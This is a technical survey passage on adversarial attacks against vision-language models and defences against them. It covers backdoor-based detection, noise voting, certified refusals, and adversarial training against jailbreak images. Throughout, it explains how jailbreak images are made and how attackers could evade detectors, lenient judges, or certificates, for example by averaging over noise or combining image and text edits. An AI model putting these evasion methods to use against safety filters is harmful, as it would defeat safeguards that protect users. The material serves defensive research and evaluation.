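Backdoor as Probe, or BaP, corrects only the images that a built-in detector flags. A backdoor is normally a hidden response that an attacker plants in a model, so that a particular trigger produces a particular output. BaP plants one for defence, with the effect of an adversarial perturbation as the trigger. The developer prepares the model once:

1. Run 1,000 ImageNet images and their attacked copies through CLIP and record the average difference in activations at one middle layer.
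2. Find the directions in that layer's input that clean images hardly use, and build a trigger direction t from the part of the average difference that lies in them.
3. Choose a target direction y in the layer's output that clean images also hardly use. Wang and colleagues derive it from an arbitrary phrase, such as "a white teapot".
4. Change the layer's weight matrix W to

$$W' = W + \frac{y\,t^{\top}}{\|t\|^2}$$

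The new matrix adds exactly y to the output when the input equals t, and nothing when the input is orthogonal to t. Clean images therefore produce almost no response along y, while attacked images usually produce a large one. This edit takes a few milliseconds and requires no training.

At test time, BaP measures the response along y and leaves the image unchanged if the response is below a fixed threshold. Otherwise, BaP takes two gradient steps that push the encoder's output away from its current value, as TTC does. It then takes one step towards the activations typical of clean images. The total correction stays within 4/255.

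BaP raised average accuracy under PGD at 1/255 from 1.0% to 52.3%, slightly above R-TPT's, but lowered clean accuracy from 63.6% to 61.1%. The TTC-like steps account for most of the gain under attack, since accuracy was 22.3% without them. At 4/255, BaP leads R-TPT under PGD (42.3% to 35.4%) but trails it under targeted APGD, a stronger attack (22.1% to 30.5%).

On ImageNet, BaP's accuracy was 39.6% under ten-step PGD at 1/255 and 34.6% under 50-step PGD at 4/255. Accuracy may have fallen only five points, despite a budget four times as large, because larger changes by an attacker unaware of the defense are easier to detect. This is more likely than the classifier having become robust, since even a robust classifier would rarely lose so little.

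Wang and colleagues also tested an attack that tries to avoid detection. With p(x) for the response along y and 1.93 as the threshold, it maximizes

$$\text{cross-entropy of the edited model} \;-\; \beta\,\max\big(p(x)-1.93,\;0\big)$$

On ImageNet at 1/255, BaP's accuracy fell from 39.6% with β = 0 to 34.0% with β = 0.01 and 27.2% with β = 0.1. With β = 1 it rose to 34.7%, because the attack concentrated on the detector and fooled the classifier less often.

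The 27.2% is probably still too high. Each of the four values of β may break different images, and an attacker can try all four on every image and keep whichever works. The attack also took only ten steps and did not differentiate through the correction. The formula in TTC's appendix could be a starting point for an end-to-end attack, since BaP's first two correction steps have nearly the same form.

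BaP helps much less on LLaVA. Wang and colleagues ran M-Attack and FOA at 16/255 on 100 COCO images and had a language model score the captions on a scale where the undefended model scores 100 on clean images. BaP raised the score from 21.1 to 24.6 under M-Attack and from 19.1 to 23.6 under FOA. Neither attack was adapted to the defence, so even these small gains were measured under conditions that favour BaP.

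### Noise and a majority of answers

Su, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SmoothGuard*, apply the idea of a noisy vote to models that write text. Free-form answers rarely match word for word, so the method groups them by meaning:

1. Make nine copies of the image with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, and keep the original as a tenth.
2. Have the model answer the user's question for all ten.
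3. Turn each answer into a vector with a small text encoder, and split the vectors into two clusters.
4. Return the answer closest to the centre of the larger cluster.

Su and colleagues tested SmoothGuard on harmful requests. For each model, they paired every request with the same adversarial image, which they had optimized in advance to make the model comply. SmoothGuard reduced the average attack success rate from 41.4% to 23.5% on LLaVA-1.5 and from 3.5% to 1.8% on Qwen2.5-VL, a newer open model on which the attack had hardly worked to begin with. The test measures how well noise disrupts one particular perturbation per model, but not how well it works against an attacker who makes an image with the noise in mind.

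Su and colleagues call their method randomized smoothing, but it provides no guarantee. A certified radius requires the lower bound on one outcome's true share of the votes to exceed one half, and ten answers are too few to establish that. Even if all nine noisy copies gave the same answer, the lower bound at the usual error probability of 0.001 would be 0.001^(1/9), or 0.46, so the procedure of Cohen and colleagues would abstain.

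More noisy copies alone would not give SmoothGuard a certificate. The theorem requires a function that classifies each copy independently, but in SmoothGuard an answer's cluster depends on the other nine answers. Applying a fixed yes-or-no test to each answer would solve this problem, but the certified radius would still be small. At this noise level, 100,000 unanimous votes certify an ℓ2 radius of 0.38, which covers ℓ∞ changes of only about 0.17/255 at LLaVA-1.5's resolution.

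Without a certified radius, nothing prevents an attacker from winning the vote. The attacker can average over the noise while searching for an image that produces the harmful answer on most noisy copies. If the search succeeds, the larger cluster would contain the harmful answers, and SmoothGuard would return one of them.

### Noise under a noise-averaged attack

To test noise against this kind of attacker, Malik and colleagues added Gaussian or uniform noise to the input images of LLaVA with plain CLIP. They attacked the model with a version of APGD-Ensemble that averages the loss over several noisy copies, using a noise range that included the defence's. Noise still raised LLaVA's captioning and question-answering scores from near zero to a level they call comparable with robust models, and mostly preserved its scores on clean images.

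This is the best evidence for noise as a defence without a certificate, because the attack accounted for the noise. However, "comparable with robust models" covers a wide range, since LLaVA's caption score under ordinary APGD-Ensemble was about three times as high with AdvXLCLIP-L as with FARE.

Malik and colleagues also measured how noise changes the image vectors that LLaVA's language model receives. Without noise, the vectors for attacked images had an average cosine similarity of 0.53 with those for the clean images, and this rose to 0.71 as the noise increased. With the adversarially trained version of AdvXLCLIP-L, the similarity was about 0.95 at every noise level, which left little room for noise to improve it.

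Malik and colleagues found that noise moves the vectors of attacked images more than those of clean ones. Xing and colleagues found the opposite for weak noise. Both findings can hold if Malik and colleagues used noise strong enough to reverse the order. Malik and colleagues also attacked through the language model, while Xing and colleagues attacked CLIP's classification. Either way, which vectors move more depends on the strength of the noise, so this difference is a fragile basis for a detector like TTC's.

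Malik and colleagues say that the improvement does not extend to fully white-box adaptive attackers, and they present noise as a practical defence against attackers who lack full knowledge. This limit is striking because an attack that averages over the noise already accounts for the whole defence when the defence adds only noise. A stronger attacker could only improve the search, by using more noise draws per step or the objective of Salman and colleagues, which lowers the average probability of a correct answer instead of raising the average loss.

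### Changing the prompt instead of the image

Another defence that takes little compute is to add a sentence to the user's prompt. Bhagwatkar and colleagues reported in 2024 that this made undefended models more robust, but they used a single APGD run. Malik and colleagues retested four versions under APGD-Ensemble at 8/255. One states that the image may be adversarially perturbed, one states that it certainly is, and the other two put a random string or a random sentence before the question. For LLaVA with plain CLIP, the gains in captioning were marginal.

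LLaVA's structure suggests why. The vision encoder doesn't take the prompt as input, so the language model receives the same corrupted vectors whatever the prompt. A different prompt can only help the model use whatever correct information is left in them. This fits another finding from the retest, that the same prompts did help models with the AdvXLCLIP-L encoder, whose vectors change much less under attack.

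*PDA* (Xu, Luo and Liu, 2026) changes the text more thoroughly. It uses a language model to paraphrase the question several times and break each paraphrase into simple questions about single visual facts. It then combines the answers, by a vote when the possible answers are fixed. The idea comes from randomized smoothing, but a vote over paraphrases gives no certified radius for changes to the image, because every paraphrase uses the same perturbed image. The paper assumes an attacker with full access to the model, and in its example, the image is optimized to change the answer to the original question. An attacker who expects paraphrases could average the loss over them, as a noise-averaging attacker does over noise.

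### The scores by attacker

The percentages below are classification accuracies for CLIP, averaged over 16 datasets unless the table names one. The two sets of TTC scores come from different versions of CLIP.

| Attacker | Defence | Attack | Budget | Without defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware | TTC | PGD | 1/255 | 2.7% | 39.2% |
| Unaware | TTC | PGD | 4/255 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
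| Unaware | TTC, rerun | Targeted APGD | 4/255 | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Unaware | R-TPT | PGD | 1/255 | 1.0% | 51.2% |
| Unaware | R-TPT | Targeted APGD | 4/255 | 0.0% | 30.5% |
| Unaware | BaP | PGD | 1/255 | 1.0% | 52.3% |
| Unaware | BaP | Targeted APGD | 4/255 | 0.0% | 22.1% |
| Unaware | SmoothGuard on LLaVA | One premade image | – | 41.4% of attacks succeed | 23.5% of attacks succeed |
| Noise-averaging | Noise on LLaVA | APGD-Ensemble | Several | Near zero | Similar to hardened models |
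| Aware of the detector only | BaP, ImageNet | PGD | 1/255 | 0.3% | 27.2% |

Only the attack on plain noise took a whole defence into account, and none of the scores for TTC, R-TPT, BaP or SmoothGuard comes from an end-to-end attack. BaP's test against an attacker who knew about the detector comes closest. In that test, adding one term to the attacker's loss lowered BaP's ImageNet score by 12 points from 39.6.

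A gradient-free attack would be an easy first check on all of these defences. Running AutoAttack's Square Attack on the deployed system would automatically include the detector, the correction and the prompt tuning. Wang and colleagues used only targeted APGD, another part of AutoAttack, which doesn't provide this check. A successful attack would show that the defence can be broken. A failed one would prove little, because random outputs can mislead a gradient-free search, as they did for Maho and colleagues.

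On present evidence, these defences don't match good adversarial training. BaP scored 27.2% on ImageNet against changes of 1/255, while the original FARE scored about 35% and ΔCLIP 60% against changes four times as large, made by attackers with full access to the defence. Those two encoders are larger than the CLIP model BaP used, but model size doesn't explain why TTC fell to 0.3% under an attack that wasn't adapted to TTC.

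## Jailbreak images: a certified refusal and adversarial training

An attacker makes a jailbreak image by altering a picture so that a model complies with a request it would normally refuse. The picture need not be related to the request, and one picture can work for many requests. A jailbreak succeeds if the answer is harmful. Harmful answers have no reference text, unlike captions, where a reference helps show whether an attack has made the caption wrong. This complicates both kinds of defence, because smoothing needs classes to vote on and adversarial training needs an output to train towards or away from.

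### Turning answers into classes

Written answers almost never match word for word. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ different ten-token answers. If every distinct answer counted as its own class, a model could refuse on every noisy copy and still have no certified radius, because it would word each refusal slightly differently and no single answer would have a majority.

Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, solve this by adding a judge, a second model that assigns each answer to a class. They describe three ways to define the classes:

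- For content moderation, the judge labels each answer "harmful" or "harmless".
- For a robot with a fixed list of commands, such as opening its gripper, each command is a class, and the judge at most corrects typing errors.
- For free-form answers, the judge groups those with the same meaning, and the largest group wins.

The experiments use the harmful/harmless label, which fits the smoothing theorem because each noisy copy gets its label independently of the others. The theorem still applies when the same noisy copy produces a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next, which may happen because LLaVA chooses its words partly at random.

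Grouping answers by meaning is less secure. The procedure compares each new answer with those already stored, so if the judge equates answer A with B and B with C, but not A with C, the groups depend on the order the answers arrive in. The procedure also uses the same sample to find the largest group and to count its votes, rather than counting on fresh copies, so it can overstate that group's share.

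### The test on LLaVA

Seferis and colleagues certified LLaVA 1.6 with Gemma 2, a language model with 9 billion parameters, as the judge. They used 40 harmful requests that Qi and others published in 2024 and an error probability of 0.001. They added noise of σ = 0.5 to the image and kept the text fixed.

With 100 noisy copies, the average certified radius was about half of what 10,000 copies gave. This agrees with an approximation that Seferis and colleagues derive for the ratio between the radii from n and N copies:

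$$\frac{R_n}{R_N} \approx \frac{1-1.64\,z/\sqrt{n}}{1-1.64\,z/\sqrt{N}}$$

Here z is 3.29 for an error probability of 0.001, so the predicted ratio for 100 and 10,000 copies is 0.49. The loss is much larger for requests where fewer of the noisy copies get a harmless answer. With 100 copies, the certified radius is about two thirds of what 10,000 would give if 95% of the copies get a harmless answer, but only about a fifth if 70% do.

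On four A100 processors, certification took 1.6 seconds with up to about 50 copies, 2.8 seconds with 100, and 38 seconds with 1,000. The 1.6 seconds is almost as fast as a single answer because the processors can work on many copies at once. Seferis and colleagues acknowledge that a busy service would need extra capacity to get this speed, since its processors are already handling other users' requests.

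Seferis and colleagues could not certify a refusal for one of the requests they plotted because LLaVA gave harmful answers to most of the noisy copies. Smoothing can only preserve a refusal that the model already gives under noise. Llama 3.2, which they describe as more strongly aligned, gave harmless answers to a larger share of noisy copies than LLaVA did.

### What a certified refusal is worth

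The certificate holds against every attacker who stays within the radius, however well the attack is adapted to the defence. But the radius is at most 1.60 in the ℓ2 norm, reached when all 10,000 noisy copies get a harmless answer. At 336×336 pixels, that covers ℓ∞ changes of only 0.7/255. Jailbreak tests commonly allow 16/255 or more, and at that budget the ℓ2 change can be more than twenty times the radius. Seferis and colleagues ran no attack on the smoothed model, so their conclusion that it provably defends against state-of-the-art attacks is too strong.

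A majority vote is also a weak guarantee against harmful text. Suppose 95% of the noisy copies get a harmless answer, which gives a radius of 0.82. A perturbation of length 0.5 could raise the share of harmful answers from 5% to 26%, and one of length 0.8 could raise it to 48%, and the certificate would still hold. An image classifier discards the minority votes, but a chatbot has to show the user one answer. If it picked one of the noisy copies' answers at random, it would often show a harmful one.

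A developer could ask for more than a majority. To guarantee that at least 99% of answers stay harmless, the radius becomes

$$R_{99} = \sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\Phi^{-1}(0.99)\right)$$

where p is the lower bound on the share of harmless answers. With 10,000 unanimous copies this is 0.44. With 100 unanimous copies p is only 0.933, so there is no such radius at all. Alternatively, the system could show only answers that the judge has labelled harmless, but its safety would then depend on the judge.

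An answer can also be labelled "harmless" without being useful. Every request in the test was harmful, so a model that refused everything, or wrote nonsense, would have perfect certified accuracy, just as the constant classifier has an excellent average radius. Noise of σ = 0.5 hides much of a picture, but a model can refuse a written request without recognising the picture. The radii therefore probably reflect how firmly LLaVA refuses the text more than how well it withstands changes to the image. Testing the smoothed model on ordinary questions about pictures would show how much the noise reduces its usefulness.

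### When the judge makes mistakes

Let p now be the true share of noisy copies that get a harmless answer, and q the share that the judge labels harmless. Sampling gives a lower bound on q, but a certificate for real harmlessness needs one on p. Seferis and colleagues assume that the judge mislabels harmful and harmless answers with the same probability e. Then

$$q = p(1-e)+(1-p)e, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{q-e}{1-2e}$$

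Under this assumption, errors move q towards one half, so if q is above one half, p is at least as large as q. Seferis and colleagues conclude that a developer can use q unchanged without knowing e, as long as e is below one half.

The conclusion fails if the judge is too lenient. Suppose it passes harmful answers as harmless at rate e but never flags a harmless one. The correct relation is then

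$$q = p+(1-p)e, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{q-e}{1-e}$$

With q = 0.95 and e = 0.1, p is 0.85/0.9, or 0.944. The judge's share is higher than the true share, so it is no longer a safe lower bound. The symmetric formula gives p = 1.06 for the same numbers, which is impossible. A judge that wrongly flags a tenth of harmless answers would label at most 90% of answers harmless, so a 95% share is inconsistent with the assumption of equal errors.

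In general, let a be the rate at which the judge passes harmful answers and b the rate at which it flags harmless ones. The true share is (q − a)/(1 − a − b), and q is a safe lower bound on it exactly when

$$q \ge \frac{a}{a+b}$$

Seferis and colleagues found that the threshold is one half when the error rates are equal. If the judge passes harmful answers ten times as often as it flags harmless ones, the threshold is 0.91.

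The table shows how much the judge's leniency reduces the radius at σ = 0.5, assuming the judge never flags a harmless answer. The values don't account for sampling error.

| Share labelled harmless | Radius without correction | Judge passes 10% of harmful answers | Judge passes 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.07 | None |

The error is minor when nearly all the labels agree and serious when the vote is close. It is easy to correct for, because (q − a)/(1 − a) never exceeds the true share, whatever b is, so a developer needs only an upper limit on a. To estimate that limit, people could label a sample of harmful answers and count how many the judge passes. The developer would then add the estimate's error probability to the vote's error probability.

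The harder problem is that a must be correct for the specific request. Harmful answers to one request tend to resemble each other, so a judge that misses one may miss most of them, even if its average error rate across requests is very low. Suppose that for some request the judge labels 90% of harmful answers harmless, and LLaVA answers harmfully on half of the noisy copies. The judge would then label 95% of all the answers harmless, giving an uncorrected radius of 0.82, although the true harmless share is 0.5, which supports no radius.

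Gemma 2 may be prone to such errors because it received only the answer, without the request or the image, so it could easily miss a short reply that is harmful only in context. Seferis and colleagues chose it as a compromise between accuracy and efficiency and did not measure its error rate.

Without a correction for the judge's errors, the certificate guarantees only that most of the judge's labels will stay "harmless". A valid correction extends the guarantee to the true labels, and it needs to account for the judge's error rate only on noisy copies of the original image. Once p has a valid lower bound on those copies, the guarantee for the true labels covers every perturbation within the radius, even if an attacker steers the model towards answers that the judge mislabels.

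### Toxic answers with hardened encoders

FARE, Sim-CLIP and AdvXLCLIP-L were trained to resist small changes to images, not to refuse requests. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik and colleagues nevertheless tested them against jailbreak images. They paired perturbed images with about 1,200 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection that tends to elicit toxic text from language models. They counted an answer as toxic if Detoxify, a text classifier, scored it above 0.5. The table gives the number of toxic answers.

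| Vision encoder in LLaVA | 16/255 | 64/255 | 128/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 573 | 503 | 541 |
| FARE | 274 | 299 | 626 |
| Sim-CLIP | 238 | 422 | 454 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, ordinary tuning | 217 | 272 | 271 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, adversarial tuning | 196 | 252 | 261 |

At 16/255, every hardened encoder cuts the number of toxic answers by more than half. At larger budgets, only AdvXLCLIP-L keeps a large advantage. FARE's count of toxic answers more than doubles between 64/255 and 128/255 and ends up higher than plain CLIP's. FARE was trained at 4/255, so at 128/255 the attacker can change each pixel by 32 times as much as in training, enough to turn a mid-grey pixel completely black or white. Such an attack can visibly redraw much of the picture, so it no longer tests resistance to small changes.

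The attack was close to adaptive, because the attacker had each model's weights, which are the whole defence. But the search fell short of the worst case. Any image permitted at 16/255 is also permitted at 64/255, so a perfect attacker would do at least as well with the larger budget, but plain CLIP's count falls from 573 to 503. Its worst-case count at 128/255 must therefore be at least 573, only slightly below FARE's 626. A better attack could easily change the ranking of these two models at the largest budget.

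A better attack might also tailor the image to each prompt. *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes images optimized for agreement with a harmful request from images optimized on a small collection of toxic text. Malik and colleagues used the toxic-text kind, which is not tailored to each prompt. Because one image can affect many answers, the 1,200 answers are not independent trials. Adversarial instruction tuning lowers AdvXLCLIP-L's count by only 10 to 21 answers, a difference that could be chance.

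Malik and colleagues don't report how many answers were toxic with unperturbed images. Some of the prompts would probably produce toxic text without an attack, so some of the 196 to 272 toxic answers that remain with AdvXLCLIP-L may not result from the attack.

Their measure of harm also differs from that of Seferis and colleagues. Detoxify detects abusive language. With plain CLIP, 443 of the 573 toxic answers at 16/255 were obscene, while only 33 contained threats. Politely worded help with a crime would probably get a low score. The results are therefore good evidence that a robust encoder makes it harder to draw abusive text from LLaVA with an image, but weaker evidence about dangerous assistance.

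### Why harmful answers are hard to cover

Adversarial training for a labelled task has to control only the probability of the correct class. Class probabilities sum to one, so if the correct class keeps a probability of 0.9 under the worst perturbation, the wrong classes together have at most 0.1, including classes that no attack in training targeted.

For a harmful request r, the quantity that matters is the total probability of every harmful answer:

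$$P(\text{harmful}\mid x+\delta, r)=\sum_{y\in H} P(y\mid x+\delta, r)$$

H is the set of all harmful answers to that request, and nobody can list them all. Suppose a perturbed image gives each of 1,000 harmful answers a probability of 0.0005, for a total of 0.5. Training that shifted all of one answer's probability to refusals would reduce the total only to 0.4995. Having a judge label enough samples gives an estimate of the total for one image, as in the certificate, but counting labels gives no gradient that ordinary training could use.

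Training could instead raise the probability of one fixed refusal. That refusal would work like a class label, since making it very likely leaves little probability for anything else. Lu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Multimodal Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, tried this on LLaVA. Their model learned the fixed refusal quickly but also gave it to legitimate questions. Its accuracy on an ordinary benchmark was 50.5%, compared with 57.7% after training on varied refusals. Varied refusals preserve more usefulness, but they are another open-ended set rather than a single label.

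The requests are open-ended too. A classifier's training set includes examples of every class it must recognize. Lu and colleagues' model, by contrast, has to generalize from 520 harmful questions to every other harmful request without refusing harmless ones that look similar.

Yin and colleagues simplify the problem by training on the openings of answers, because writing a complete harmful reply to every request would be difficult and require manual work. For each harmful request, a language model writes an affirmative opening c, which agrees to help, and a refusal s. Many harmful answers begin by agreeing, so making such openings unlikely suppresses the answers that continue from them. This training may not suppress a harmful answer that begins with a warning or goes straight to the content.

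Their method, SafeMLLM, leaves the vision encoder frozen and updates the layers that connect it to the language model, along with the language model itself. During training, the perturbation P consists of extra vectors placed directly in the language model's input, before and after the request. They stand in for an adversarial image and adversarial text, which saves running the encoder at every attack step. The model then learns to refuse despite the perturbation, by minimizing

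$$-\log \pi(s\mid P,r)-\lambda\log S\big(\log \pi(s\mid P,r)-\log \pi(c\mid P,r)\big)$$

where π is the model's probability for a text, S the logistic function and λ a constant. The first term makes the refusal likely, and the second makes it more likely than the affirmative opening. A separate loss on ordinary questions about images is meant to preserve the model's usefulness.

Yin and colleagues report that SafeMLLM defends six models effectively against six attack methods. The attacker has the defended model's trained weights, so the white-box attacks run directly on it. But they use the implementations and settings from the original attack papers, and do not redesign the attacks for SafeMLLM. One of the two attacks that perturb images is optimized to make the model begin its answer affirmatively, much like the attack used in training. The other makes toxic text more likely in general,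 so it better tests whether the training covers harmful answers that begin in other ways.

### Adversarial training of the projection and language model

ProEAT, the method of Lu and colleagues, also keeps the vision encoder fixed and trains the projection and the language model. It perturbs images within 8/255 and changes the text of the requests. The projection learns to give perturbed and clean images similar vectors, while the language model learns to refuse harmful requests and to keep answering ordinary ones. During training, ProEAT gives more weight to whichever of these two goals has recently had the larger loss.

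Adversarial instruction tuning with a plain CLIP encoder ruined LLaVA's captions. Refusals are easier to protect than captions because the language model can refuse a harmful request in the text without identifying what the picture shows. This would not help if the harm could be recognised only from the picture.

The table gives attack success rates for LLaVA-1.5 from two kinds of test. The first uses a fixed collection of attacks that do not depend on the defended model. In the second, Lu and colleagues ran three attacks against the trained model, with 100 attempts each, and assumed that the attacker knew the defence.

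| Test | Attacker | Original LLaVA | After ProEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep pictures | Fixed collection | 36% | 18% |
| Query-relevant pictures | Fixed collection | 32% | 0% |
| Text templates | Fixed collection | 69% | 8% |
| BAP (image and text) | Knows the defence | 68% | 2% |
| GCG (text) | Knows the defence | 98% | 8% |
| AutoDAN (text) | Knows the defence | 100% | 8% |

The fixed collections are a poor test of adversarial robustness. VLGuard trains a model on safe answers to harmful requests, with no attack in the training loop. In the same comparison, its attack success rate was 0% on both sets of pictures, lower than ProEAT's on one and equal on the other. Yin and colleagues also found that VLGuard withstood FigStep but failed against two white-box attacks, one on the image and one on the text. A model can evidently learn to recognise a familiar kind of jailbreak and still be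 easy to attack with gradients.

For the same reason, the fixed collections do not support Lu and colleagues' claim that training the projection is more effective than hardening the encoder. In their comparison, a FARE-type encoder lowered FigStep's success rate only from 36% to 34%, while ProEAT reached 4%. But these images work through visible content, not small pixel changes. A good robust encoder should pass that content on to the language model, and the refusal should come from there.

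Several of the published figures are also hard to reconcile. For what appears to be the same version of LLaVA, with 57.7% accuracy, different comparisons in the paper give attack success rates of 0%, 16% and 27% for query-relevant pictures. For Bunny, a smaller multimodal model, the main results report an average attack success rate of 0.2% and 54.7% accuracy. But in a breakdown by training epoch, accuracy was 54.7% after the first epoch, when up to 17% of attacks still succeeded. Success rates fell to almost zero only after the second epoch, when accuracy was 52.7%. The training therefore probably reduces usefulness by more than the 1% that Lu and colleagues report.

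In an ablation on Bunny, training with perturbed text alone left the average attack success rate at 27%, the same as with no defence, whereas training with perturbed images alone lowered it to 7%. Most of the attacks in that average are on the text, so it is unclear why the perturbed images helped so much more.

The tests with an informed attacker are more relevant, but they fall short of a full adaptive evaluation. Lu and colleagues do not describe adapting the three attacks to ProEAT, and GCG also produced the perturbed text used to train it. Their general threat model gives the attacker only public access to the model, but GCG needs the model's gradients, so it is not clear how much access the attacker had in each test. With 100 attempts, a measured rate of 2% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%, and 8% with a true rate of up to about 15%. If the judge was lenient and missed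 30% of harmful answers, a measured 8% would mean about 11%.

Adaptive testing in 2025 overturned many of the results reported for defences against text jailbreaks, so the two 8% figures warrant caution. Only the BAP test uses a perturbed image, so the only evidence that ProEAT withstands an informed attacker who alters the image is 100 attempts with one existing attack.

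## Attacks that change the image and the text together

An image certificate holds for one fixed text. If an attacker also edits the question, the votes change and the old radius no longer applies. For example, LLaVA's certified refusals hold only if the wording of the request stays exactly the same.

*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a meme captioned "Look how many people love you". A safety filter rates the picture and the sentence harmless on their own but unsafe together, and replacing "love" with "hate" can flip its verdict on the pair. *VLATTACK* (2023) reports that altering only the image or only the text often fails because one change isn't enough to break the connection between them, so its attack searches over pairs of altered images and altered texts.

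Images and text need different measures of change. The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms can measure small changes in pixel values, but they don't suit text, because a model represents text as entries in a vocabulary, and neighbouring entries may be unrelated. Text budgets therefore count edits, such as replaced tokens, appended tokens or changed characters. These counts measure changes in meaning poorly, since replacing one token can reverse what a sentence means, while a faithful paraphrase may replace nearly all of its tokens.

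### Voting over random samples of the input

*MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) treats each modality as a list of elements, such as pixels or video frames. It counts the changed elements in every modality, so it needs no norm. The defence keeps a few random elements of each list and runs the model on them. It repeats this 100 times and returns the most frequent answer.

Suppose modality i has n_i elements, the defence keeps k_i of them, and the attacker may alter r_i in any way. The chance that a sample contains no altered element is

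$$q=\prod_i \binom{n_i-r_i}{k_i}\Big/\binom{n_i}{k_i}$$

The factors multiply because the defence samples each modality independently. Samples without altered elements look the same before and after the attack, so the attacker can change any class's share of the votes by at most 1 − q. Apart from tiny rounding terms, the winning class A therefore keeps its lead over the runner-up B if

$$p_A-p_B \;\ge\; 2(1-q)$$

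For attacks that add or delete elements, the theorem has similar conditions.

Wang and colleagues tested MMCert on recognising emotions from video and sound, and on marking the road in a colour image paired with a depth image. Neither task involves text. They trained the models on inputs with at least 95% of the elements removed, because ordinary models do badly on such sparse inputs.

Randomized ablation, an older method than MMCert, samples from a single pool of all the elements. On the emotion task, with eight video frames and eight audio frames altered, it certified none of the clips, while MMCert certified more than 40%.

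The number of samples explains much of that gap. Each clip has 108 video frames and 79,380 audio frames. MMCert keeps 5 video frames and 1,000 audio frames, so it has a 61% chance of missing all sixteen altered frames. Randomized ablation keeps 3,000 frames from the combined pool and has a 54% chance. If all the other votes go to the runner-up, MMCert needs a vote share of at least 0.89 for the winning label, and randomized ablation needs 0.96. With 100 samples, even a unanimous vote can establish a share of at most 0.933 at the error probability of 0.001, so randomized ablation would have scored zero with any model. With 10,000 samples, it could have certified some clips. MMCert's sampling is better, but the comparison overstates its advantage.

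The small sample probably also explains why MMCert's certified accuracy falls to zero when the attacker alters ten frames of each kind. More samples would help only slightly, because q must exceed one half, and with these settings q falls below one half at twelve frames of each kind. On the road task, the limit is 31 of the 465,750 pixels in each image. The attacker may change those pixels to any colour, but the certificate doesn't cover an ordinary ℓ∞ attack, which changes nearly every pixel slightly.

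### Why two certificates don't add up

Hybrid smoothing, the method of Delattre and colleagues, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image and replaces each token in the exposed part of the text with probability β. A safety filter then labels each noisy image-text pair "safe" or "unsafe". The smoothed filter flags the original pair when p_A, the share of noisy pairs labelled unsafe, exceeds a threshold τ. The certificate covers every attack that makes up to d text changes and moves the image by an ℓ2 distance of up to ε.

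As in image-only smoothing, the proof looks for the filter that would lose the most unsafe votes under attack. Let x₁ be the original text, x₁′ the altered text and z₁ a noisy text. The ratio

$$\gamma(z_1)=\frac{p(z_1\mid x_1')}{p(z_1\mid x_1)}$$

is small when z₁ is more typical of the original. Noisy images have a similar ratio, and a noisy pair's ratio is the product of the two. The worst filter flags exactly the pairs whose product is below some cut-off t, which has to match the observed share:

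$$p_A=\sum_{z_1}p(z_1\mid x_1)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{2\sigma}+\frac{\sigma}{\varepsilon}\log\frac{t}{\gamma(z_1)}\right)$$

After the attack, the same filter still flags a share of

$$p_{\text{adv}}=\sum_{z_1}p(z_1\mid x_1')\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sigma}{\varepsilon}\log\frac{t}{\gamma(z_1)}-\frac{\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right)$$

The theorem takes the lowest value of p_adv over all permitted texts x₁′. If it is above τ, the pair stays flagged.

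The cut-off applies to a product, so a noisy pair can fall on the flagged side when its text is very typical of the original, even if its image is not. One cut-off for text and one for images can't together describe the same set of pairs, so a developer can't prove the two guarantees separately and then combine them. With text alone, many noisy versions have exactly the same ratio, and the worst filter may have to split a tie. Adding Gaussian noise to the image removes the ties, so exactly one value of t fits.

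An example with simple text noise shows how much the two attacks reinforce each other. Suppose the defence blanks out tokens instead of replacing them, and the attacker swaps d existing tokens. A noisy text can come from both the original and the altered version only if the noise blanks all d swapped tokens, which happens with probability βᵈ. The formulas then reduce to

$$p_{\text{adv}}=\beta^d\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{p_A-1+\beta^d}{\beta^d}\right)-\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right)$$

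With β = 0.6, σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and an ordinary majority threshold of one half, the guaranteed share of unsafe votes is:

| Attack | Guaranteed share | Certified? |
|---|---|---|
| One swapped token | 0.59 | Yes |
| Image change of length 1.0 | 0.63 | Yes |
| Both together | 0.33 | No |

Each attack fails alone, but together they defeat at least one filter with these votes. If the attacker can swap one token, the certified image radius is 0.58, half the radius of 1.16 when the text is fixed.

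### Results on a safety filter

The main experiments use LLaVA-Guard, a multimodal language model trained to label content as safe or unsafe. Delattre and colleagues built 400 test cases from Hateful Memes, a collection of captioned pictures, keeping only those where LLaVA-Guard flags the image and text together but neither one alone. The attacker appends up to d tokens to the text, as in a typical prompt injection, and perturbs the image. The defence replaces tokens only in the appended part, with β = 0.25, and cleans the noisy images with a denoiser.

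The averages below cover the roughly 100 cases where at least one method certified something.

| Method | Certified image radius (ℓ2) | Certified appended tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Image noise only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text noise only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Hybrid smoothing | 3.76 | 3.07 |

Delattre and colleagues conclude from these figures in their presentation slides that the joint certificate loses little, but the last row doesn't give a single joint guarantee. The radius of 3.76 holds with one appended token, and 3.07 is the average of the largest token budgets. A separate test with the same β and σ = 1.0 gives an average image radius of 3.21 at the largest token budget. With three appended tokens and an image change of 0.5, only 38% of cases were certified at σ = 0.5 and 36% at σ = 1.0.

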